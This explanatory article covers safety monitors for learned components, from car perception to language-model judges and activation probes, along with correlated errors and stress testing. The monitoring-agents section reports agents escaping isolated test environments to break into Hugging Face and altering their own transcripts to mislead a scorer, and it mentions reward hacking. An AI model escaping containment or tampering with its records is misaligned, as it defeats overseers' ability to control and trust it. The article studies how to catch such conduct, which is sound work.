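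Exchangeability often fails in practice. If engineers calibrate a car's monitor in July, ordinary images in November may all score as unusual, and false alarms can exceed the limit. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights as conditions change. Its theorem provides a false-alarm guarantee without exchangeability, but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any anomalies.

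### Uncertainty monitors

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and the simplest uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when that probability is low. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that answers with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. According to the National Academies, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must match operating conditions as closely as possible.

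A detector can be well calibrated on average but overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a detector has 99% confidence in every answer. It is right on 99.9% of daytime images, which make up 90% of the total, and on 91% of nighttime images. Overall it is right 99% of the time, which matches its confidence, but the monitor never raises an alarm about the errors at night. The Academies therefore want engineers to measure calibration separately for each scenario.

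Developers can train several networks for the same task and compare their answers. Such an ensemble can help show where uncertainty comes from. If three networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, the training data probably did not determine the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. If all three give 0.5, the image itself is probably ambiguous, perhaps because it shows a distant figure in rain. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and a better sensor may help where more training data would not.

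An ensemble gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake, which is more likely if they share training data.

### Forecasting failures of the whole system

A component's error does not always endanger the system. A car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry, for example, does no harm if it keeps a safe distance. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) use this example to argue that a monitor should predict when the whole system will break a safety requirement. Their monitor uses a component's outputs and the conditions around it, so it works even when the component's supplier keeps the network and its training data secret.

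They tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network. The aircraft had to stay within 5 metres of the centre line and point within 5 degrees of the line's direction. For the first requirement, the safety metric is

y = |distance from the centre line| − 5,

so the aircraft breaks the requirement whenever y is 0 or more.

The monitor receives the network's recent outputs, recent values of y, and fixed conditions such as the angle of the sun. It forecasts a probability distribution for y over the next three seconds, roughly the time a person would need to take over. Engineers choose which percentile of the forecast must reach 0 to raise an alarm, such as the median or, at the most cautious setting, the 99.5th percentile. If the median forecast is 4 metres from the line and the 99.5th percentile is 5.5 metres, the most cautious setting raises an alarm but the median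 setting does not.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks using data from 1,996 taxiing runs, averaging 200 seconds each, and 175 episodes of simulated driving, averaging 17.5 seconds each. A Temporal Fusion Transformer performed best, and its results are below. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were right.

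| Requirement | Recall, median setting | Precision, median setting | Recall, cautious setting | Precision, cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: distance from line | 98.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft: direction | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car: distance from centre of lane | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The aircraft's distance from the line was the easiest to forecast. The monitor missed about 17 of roughly 49,000 distance violations, counting each time step separately, so the 100% detection rate is rounded. Direction was harder to forecast, partly because violations were rarer. At the cautious setting, more than two-thirds of the direction alarms were false.

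The task was easier in the experiment than it would be in service. The researchers trained the monitor on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the later part, so they never tested it on an entirely new run. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and that kind of violation is easy to forecast once it has begun.

The monitor also received the true recent distance from the centre line. An aircraft in service would need an accurate independent position sensor to supply it, and a conventional guard could use that sensor to enforce the 5-metre limit directly. One of the other forecasting networks used the true distances and the fixed conditions but not the steering network's outputs. At the cautious setting, its recall was also 100%, but its precision was 71%, compared with the monitor's 92%. The steering network's outputs may therefore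 mainly help to avoid false alarms, although the two forecasters also differ in design.

The best forecaster was fast enough, taking about 2 milliseconds when one autonomous racing competition allows 10 milliseconds for planning and control. Predictions were generally less accurate 12 seconds ahead than three seconds ahead, so a monitor that gives people more time to react will usually make more mistakes.

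Monitors can also combine learned and conventional checks. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* describes one, for a similar taxiing system, that uses statistical analysis together with rules about how values may change over time.

### Language models as judges

Agents that write software or answer email have no simple measure of error, such as distance from a centre line, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives a record of the agent's actions, and often the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a task before acting), and flags anything that looks wrong.

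monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, as the main oversight of agents that AI companies use internally. They propose that independent evaluators work inside these companies and test specific claims about the monitors. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of agents. Another is that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and a third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust.

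An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why coverage needs its own test. Agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running. Henry (2026) concludes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the incident is not evidence against monitoring, because nobody had tried it. OpenAI's estimate is not strong evidence for monitoring either, because OpenAI made it after the incident and about its own product.

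Coverage limits how many bad actions even an accurate judge can catch. A judge that monitors 60% of the agents' work and catches 95% of the bad actions in it catches 57% of the total, assuming bad actions are equally common in the other 40%.

Agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. A record that the agent cannot edit would prevent such alterations, but it would not make the agent's written reasoning complete or honest.

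Evidence on how well judges work is still limited. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A judge built from the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes.

### Monitors of internal activity

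Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Internal monitors use a model's activations instead of its text, so they can detect some things that never appear in the text.

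The most common type is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Developers label activations from examples of good and bad behaviour and train the probe to tell the two apart. The probe adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking while the model is still working. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells tools for examining AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

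A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it detects, which developers may not have for a new kind of fault. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons, the basic units of a network, could detect behaviour without extra training. They chose each neuron based on the passages that activated it most strongly and its effect on the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

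Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into text. They start with two copies of the language model under study. The first converts an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone:

activation → text → reconstructed activation.

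Training reduces the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction, so the text has to carry much of the activation's information for the second copy to rebuild it. No one has to label examples or decide in advance what to look for.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or understandable, so the two copies could in principle converge on wording that works for reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training continued. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors were better at investigating a deliberately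 misaligned model when they had these descriptions.

A tool that works well in an audit may still work poorly as a monitor. Auditors can follow up a misleading description with other tests, but a monitor may have to determine within seconds whether to stop an agent. Lindsey nevertheless argues that the declining value of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

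Such monitors also require access to the model's activations, which a company using another company's model over the internet usually lacks. Even in OpenAI's incident, investigators seem to have had little beyond the agents' transcripts and messages. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, and METR noted that it could not query the main model involved.

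### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. Out of a million actions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

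Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct, so reviewers would see about 105 false alarms for every real one. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 bad actions, under 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to almost half.

The same arithmetic applies to test results such as those of Sharifi and colleagues, whose data contained far more violations than ordinary taxiing would. At the cautious setting, alarms about the distance from the centre line were right 92.4% of the time, or about 12 true alarms for every false one. If violations were 100 times rarer relative to safe moments and the monitor performed as well as before, there would be about 12 true alarms for every 100 false ones, so only 11% of alarms would be right.

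False alarms add up in systems with many components. Suppose a task passes through 20 agents, each with a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of sound operations. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a sound task is stopped somewhere along the chain is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To bring this down to 1%, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. A conformal detector would need at least 1,999 calibration cases to set a threshold that strict, and it would then miss more bad actions.

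*GridAnchor* (2026) instead limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which analyses many p-values together. The paper applies conformal detection to claims that specialised AI agents in an electricity grid send one another, which few earlier studies of energy systems had tried to verify.

Even with this limit, most alarms over a long period can be false. Suppose engineers set the limit at 10% and test messages in batches of 100. Any alarm in a batch with no bad messages is false, and the procedure allows alarms in up to 10% of such batches. If one message in 10,000 is bad, only about 1% of batches contain one. Out of 10,000 batches, about 990 could then have only false alarms, and at most about 100 could have a true one.

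### Second looks and graded responses

A staged check can remove most false alarms with a reasonable amount of compute. One monitor, which needs little compute, examines every action, and a slower one that needs more examines only the actions the first one flags. In the example with a million actions, the second monitor would examine 10,094. If it also catches 95% of the bad actions among those and raises false alarms on 1% of the sound ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the final alarms are then right, compared with under 1% before.

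If the second monitor costs 50 times as much per action as the first, the two stages together cost about 1.5 times as much as the first alone, compared with 50 times as much for using the second on every action. But a bad action now goes undetected if either monitor misses it, so overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%.

These figures hold only if the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's. If the second monitor repeats half of the first's false alarms, about 5,000 remain, and fewer than 2% of the final alarms are right. A second check is therefore most useful when it uses new evidence, such as data from another sensor or the customer's actual order.

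The response to an alarm can also depend on how certain the monitor is. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let its vision system recognise the object. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

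A low success rate is easier to accept when the response to each alarm is mild. In the million-action example, there are about 106 alarms for each bad action caught, so responding is worthwhile if catching one prevents more than 106 times the harm that a single response causes. Holding a refund for ten minutes on every alarm adds up to about 18 hours of delay per bad refund caught, spread over 106 customers, and many companies would accept that. Cancelling 105 valid refunds to stop a bad one would be much harder to justify.

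Holding an action works only if waiting is safe and the action has not already taken effect. A company can delay a refund, but it cannot recall customer data after an agent has emailed it to a stranger. A car that slows sharply on a freeway endangers the traffic behind it.

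## Independence: do the checker and the checked fail together?

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, and each fails on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is any occasion on which it has to respond. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, so both should fail together only once in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive. The correct formula is

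P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates assumes that the second channel is as likely to fail on demands that defeat the first as on any others. If the second fails on one in ten of the demands that defeat the first, both fail together once in 100,000 demands, which is 1,000 times the rate obtained by multiplying.

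Testing can't realistically show whether the checker and the checked fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that engineers need about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and about 460 million for a rate of one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability.

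Bloomfield and Rushby point out that every channel may also fail together because some situations are hard to interpret. One example is a San Francisco accident in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person for several yards. A second channel would help little if neither channel's training data contained anything similar.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

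In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, and cheap code from language models has recently revived interest in it, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Supporters of the method assumed that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. Two early experiments counted an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a shared mistake.

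*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

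Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 tests on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which chance cannot explain. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students' common training does not seem to explain the shared faults either, because the ones the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles at which they do. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of all faults involved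 two or more programs.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all did the same job. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper did not claim the method was useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed by majority vote. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average can't be assumed to hold for any particular group.

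### Cases that are hard for everyone

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed a model that explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Littlewood and colleagues set it out as follows. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program fails on it if a randomly chosen team wrote the program. For any single input, two separate teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

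P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term is the naive product. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. A failure by one program is evidence that the input is a hard one, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented system that has only five possible inputs:

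| Input | Share of demands | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

One program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of demands, but they actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When the first program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time, so it adds some protection, but far less than would be expected from its own failure rate.

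Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, so

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose half of all driving is at night. One detector misses 1% of obstacles at night and none by day, and another does the reverse. Each misses 0.5% overall, but they never miss the same obstacle.

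Engineers can rarely use either model to predict how often a real pair will fail, because measuring the difficulty of a single input would require commissioning many programs and running them all on it. The models are more useful for guiding design, because they show that a checker should rarely fail on the inputs where the main component is most likely to fail.

### The formula for false agreement

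When two components judge the same cases, engineers can measure the overlap in their errors directly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two language models that judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept, is

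FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), because the two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong.

If two models each accept 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of false claims. With ρ = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.0475 = 1.425%, for a total of about 1.7%. The table also shows how many of one model's errors are exposed because the other model disagrees.

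| Correlation ρ | False agreement | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The rarer the errors, the more a given correlation raises the rate of joint failure above what independence would predict. For the two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands, independence would give a joint failure rate of one in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.0001 doubles that rate, and a correlation of 0.3 makes it about 3,000 times as high. Testing could not rule out a correlation of 0.0001, so an engineer cannot rely on the figure of one in 100 million.

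### Measurements on language models

Two highly accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both would be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

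The researchers applied the similarity measure to 130 models on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

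The result means that developers cannot expect progress in accuracy to make checkers more independent. More similar errors do not necessarily mean more false agreement, though, because better models also make fewer errors. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, and multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how agents fail on long tasks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from extra judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

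n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges would hardly help, because at the same average correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two further sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel's effective number of votes to 1.94.

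Kohli's other results weaken the objection that many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous and that judges who disagree with most people may share a reasonable interpretation. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses when one was definitely correct.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 votes, even fewer than the full set.

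Gorbett and colleagues found in November 2026 that lower correlation may not reduce false agreement much. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. They compared the models' text answers with probes on their activations. For one type of probe, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

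Two families distorted the averages because each contained only one model, which was less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without these two models, mixing families still reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with the first type of probe, but made no difference with the second. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

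After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% for text answers to 9.1%. In the formula, the independence term p₁p₂ fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The improvement therefore came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were no more independent than those of the text answers.

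### A lower bound without labels

To calculate false agreement, engineers need to know which claims are false, and in operation they usually do not. Gorbett and colleagues therefore devised a lower bound, the "consistency floor", that needs no labels:

1. Pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger.
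2. Ask each model about both claims separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on their rate of false agreement. For example, suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. Their rate of false agreement is 10%, and the lower bound is 6%.

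On the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip, their answers are consistent and look exactly like two correct answers. For example, an agent and its judge may both accept the claim that a customer is entitled to a refund and reject the claim that the customer is not. If the customer is not entitled, their answers don't reveal the error. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic based only on unlabelled answers can identify such errors, because the same answers would be correct if the true and false claims were swapped.

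After correction for the tendency to answer "yes", the floor revealed between 30% and 78% of false agreements in text answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a checker to be consistent can therefore make the floor less informative, because it removes contradictions without necessarily removing errors. A low floor is only weak evidence that two models are independent. A high floor proves that they share errors, but only if the two claims in each pair cannot both be true, since otherwise accepting both may be correct.

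The floor measures shared errors but cannot be used to identify all of them. To choose which accepted claims a person should review, Gorbett and colleagues ranked them by how close the less certain of two probes was to changing its answer. In the least certain 10%, about 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. People would have to review about four claims for each error they caught, and errors that both probes made confidently would stay near the bottom of the list.

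### When judges prefer familiar work

The experiments on false agreement used fixed claims that neither model had written, but a judge usually assesses another model's work and may be more lenient towards work like its own. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and many other models. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and the judges marked the answers without seeing the correct ones. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the mark the judge gave it averaged 0.84.

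Part of the link between a model's similarity to its judge and the marks it receives is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. But the link remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

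Goel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own output. An agent choosing between its own draft and an expert's correction might therefore reject the correction even when it is better. The experiment with nine judges did not test this, because it included no human work.

A developer needs to know how often the judge accepts bad work from the agent it monitors. A general test of the judge can underestimate this rate if most of the test answers came from models that resemble the judge less than the agent does. Using a different model as the judge is not enough to prevent bias, because judges also favor other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

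### Comparing the remedies

A different model family is the easiest remedy to obtain, but evidence from Kohli and from Gorbett and colleagues suggests that it often achieves little. Keeping development teams apart can also have a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements, which would affect every program written from them, even if the programs were developed separately.

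Different training data should help more in principle, because a situation missing from one data set might appear in the other, but the direct evidence is limited. When Gorbett and colleagues trained two probes on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other, and false agreement did not change. However, the split did not change the training data of the language models underneath, where a shared misconception would probably originate. The same concern applies when a company builds several tools on one model, as Waymo does with its driving software, simulator and critic.

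Whether a more accurate checker is better than a more independent one depends on how common errors are. In the following invented cases, the main component and the checker start with equal error rates and a correlation of 0.3.

| Change | False agreement if both err on 20% of cases | False agreement if both err on 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 1.68% |
| Halve the correlation | 6.4% | 0.96% |
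| Halve the checker's error rate | 5.6% | 1.15% |

At high error rates, accuracy helps more than independence. This fits the results of Gorbett and colleagues, whose probes were often wrong on around a fifth of claims. But independence helps more at a 5% error rate, so their finding that diversity hardly matters may not hold for the highly accurate components that safety engineers mostly want to use.

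The table also uses the same correlation with the main component for a more accurate checker as for the old one, but the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests the correlation may be higher. In the 5% case, halving the checker's error rate would bring no benefit if the correlation rose from 0.3 to about 0.46, so a developer who upgrades a checker needs to measure the overlap again.

Giving the checker different evidence can help when changing its model would not. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived. If the agent and the judge both read only the customer's email, they may both approve the refund, even if they are excellent models from different companies. A judge that can see the carrier's delivery record may catch the lie, even if it is the same model as the agent, because the record makes the lie easy to detect. Aircraft designers use the same idea when they measure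 speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles.

A car's safety channel often shares the main system's world model, which is its internal picture of the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a channel cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that model, even if a different team wrote the channel. In these cases both systems make the same errors, so false agreement reaches its upper limit.

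The safety channel could have its own sensors or use the same sensors with different perception software. Separate sensors offer more protection, because different software cannot recover what a shared camera never recorded. But even separate sensors can share hard cases, such as dense fog, which impairs both cameras and lidar.

Two world models will also sometimes disagree, so the car needs a rule for handling disagreements. If it brakes when either model contains an obstacle, it will react to the false detections of both. If it brakes only when both contain one, a missed detection in either can cause a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can manage separate models without false alarms, and prefer to combine different perception systems into one model. Combining them can introduce new faults, as in the Uber crash, where the software kept switching between its sensors' conflicting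 classifications.

Diversity therefore has a modest role in the safety argument. If a second learned channel catches some of the first one's errors, the conventional emergency brake intervenes less often, and its crude stops are easier to tolerate. The two learned channels don't need to be independent for this benefit, as long as the brake can detect what both have missed.

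## Learned simulators, test generators and critics before deployment

Before a car carries passengers, developers can drive it in simulation to look for errors that its channels share. People could not set up or review enough simulated miles by hand, so machine learning now does much of this work. A learned simulator produces the scene and surrounding traffic, a test generator searches for situations in which the car fails, and a critic scores the driving.

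Replaying recorded drives is not enough to test a self-driving car, because the other road users don't react to what it does. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the vehicle behind keeps its original speed and may run into it. Waymo compares this "open-loop" simulation to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users do react to the car. This requires a model of how people drive, which developers can train on records of real traffic.

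### Searching for failures

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) separates finding individual failures from estimating how often they occur, and notes that methods for finding them usually cover only a limited part of the ways a system can fail. An engineer needs one clear example of a fault to fix it, but a company deciding whether to release a car needs to know how often it will crash.

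A well-known search method is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It receives:

- log p(x) at each step, where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x it has chosen
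- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one.

The miss distance shows the agent which unsuccessful runs came close to a failure. The logarithms make it prefer likely failures, because the logarithms of several probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product. Suppose the agent can cause a collision with three sensor errors that each have a probability of 0.1, or with one violent swerve that has a probability of 0.00001. The three errors together have a probability of 0.001 and score −6.9, while the swerve scores −11.5, so the agent learns to use the errors. Without the logarithms, it could steer an oncoming car into the tested one at the last moment, and engineers would learn nothing from the collision.

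The method needs no access to the tested system's code. The ACAS X prototype was compiled software with hidden internal state, so the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. Reusing the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tended to produce unavoidable crashes and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, they reduced both problems by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

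Most early demonstrations used simple academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial driving system for lorries, with support from the lorry-automation company Torc Robotics. In simulation, a vehicle cut in front of the lorry while the test generator added errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compared random errors with stress testing and with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The researchers repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the most dangerous errors it had produced.

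| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

These percentages are not crash rates for the road. Stress testing reached 94.6% because the agent had learned which errors cause collisions. The random test had no failures in 2,000 runs, but this does not prove the lorry safe even for this one manoeuvre, because the failure rate could still be as high as one in 670, at 95% confidence.

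Stress testing used the fewest resources but found the least informative failures. It kept repeating similar patterns, and its sequences of errors were much less probable than those from the diffusion model. The diffusion model produced nine collisions, but only five were failures of the planner. The lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other four. Warner and colleagues extracted three typical patterns of error from the stress-test collisions. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried, which gives engineers a small set of faults to investigate.

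### Estimating how often failures happen

Importance sampling turns the results of a deliberately biased test into an estimate for ordinary traffic. The test makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, and each failure then counts in proportion to its real probability. If P(x) is the probability of a run x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, the weight of the run is

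W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. A failure that the test produces 1,000 times too often therefore counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a cyclist swerves out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the test generator makes this happen on one trip in 100. In 10,000 test trips it happens about 100 times, and the car hits the cyclist in 40 of them. Each collision has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001. The estimated collision rate is 40 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or four per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million trips to produce 40 such collisions.

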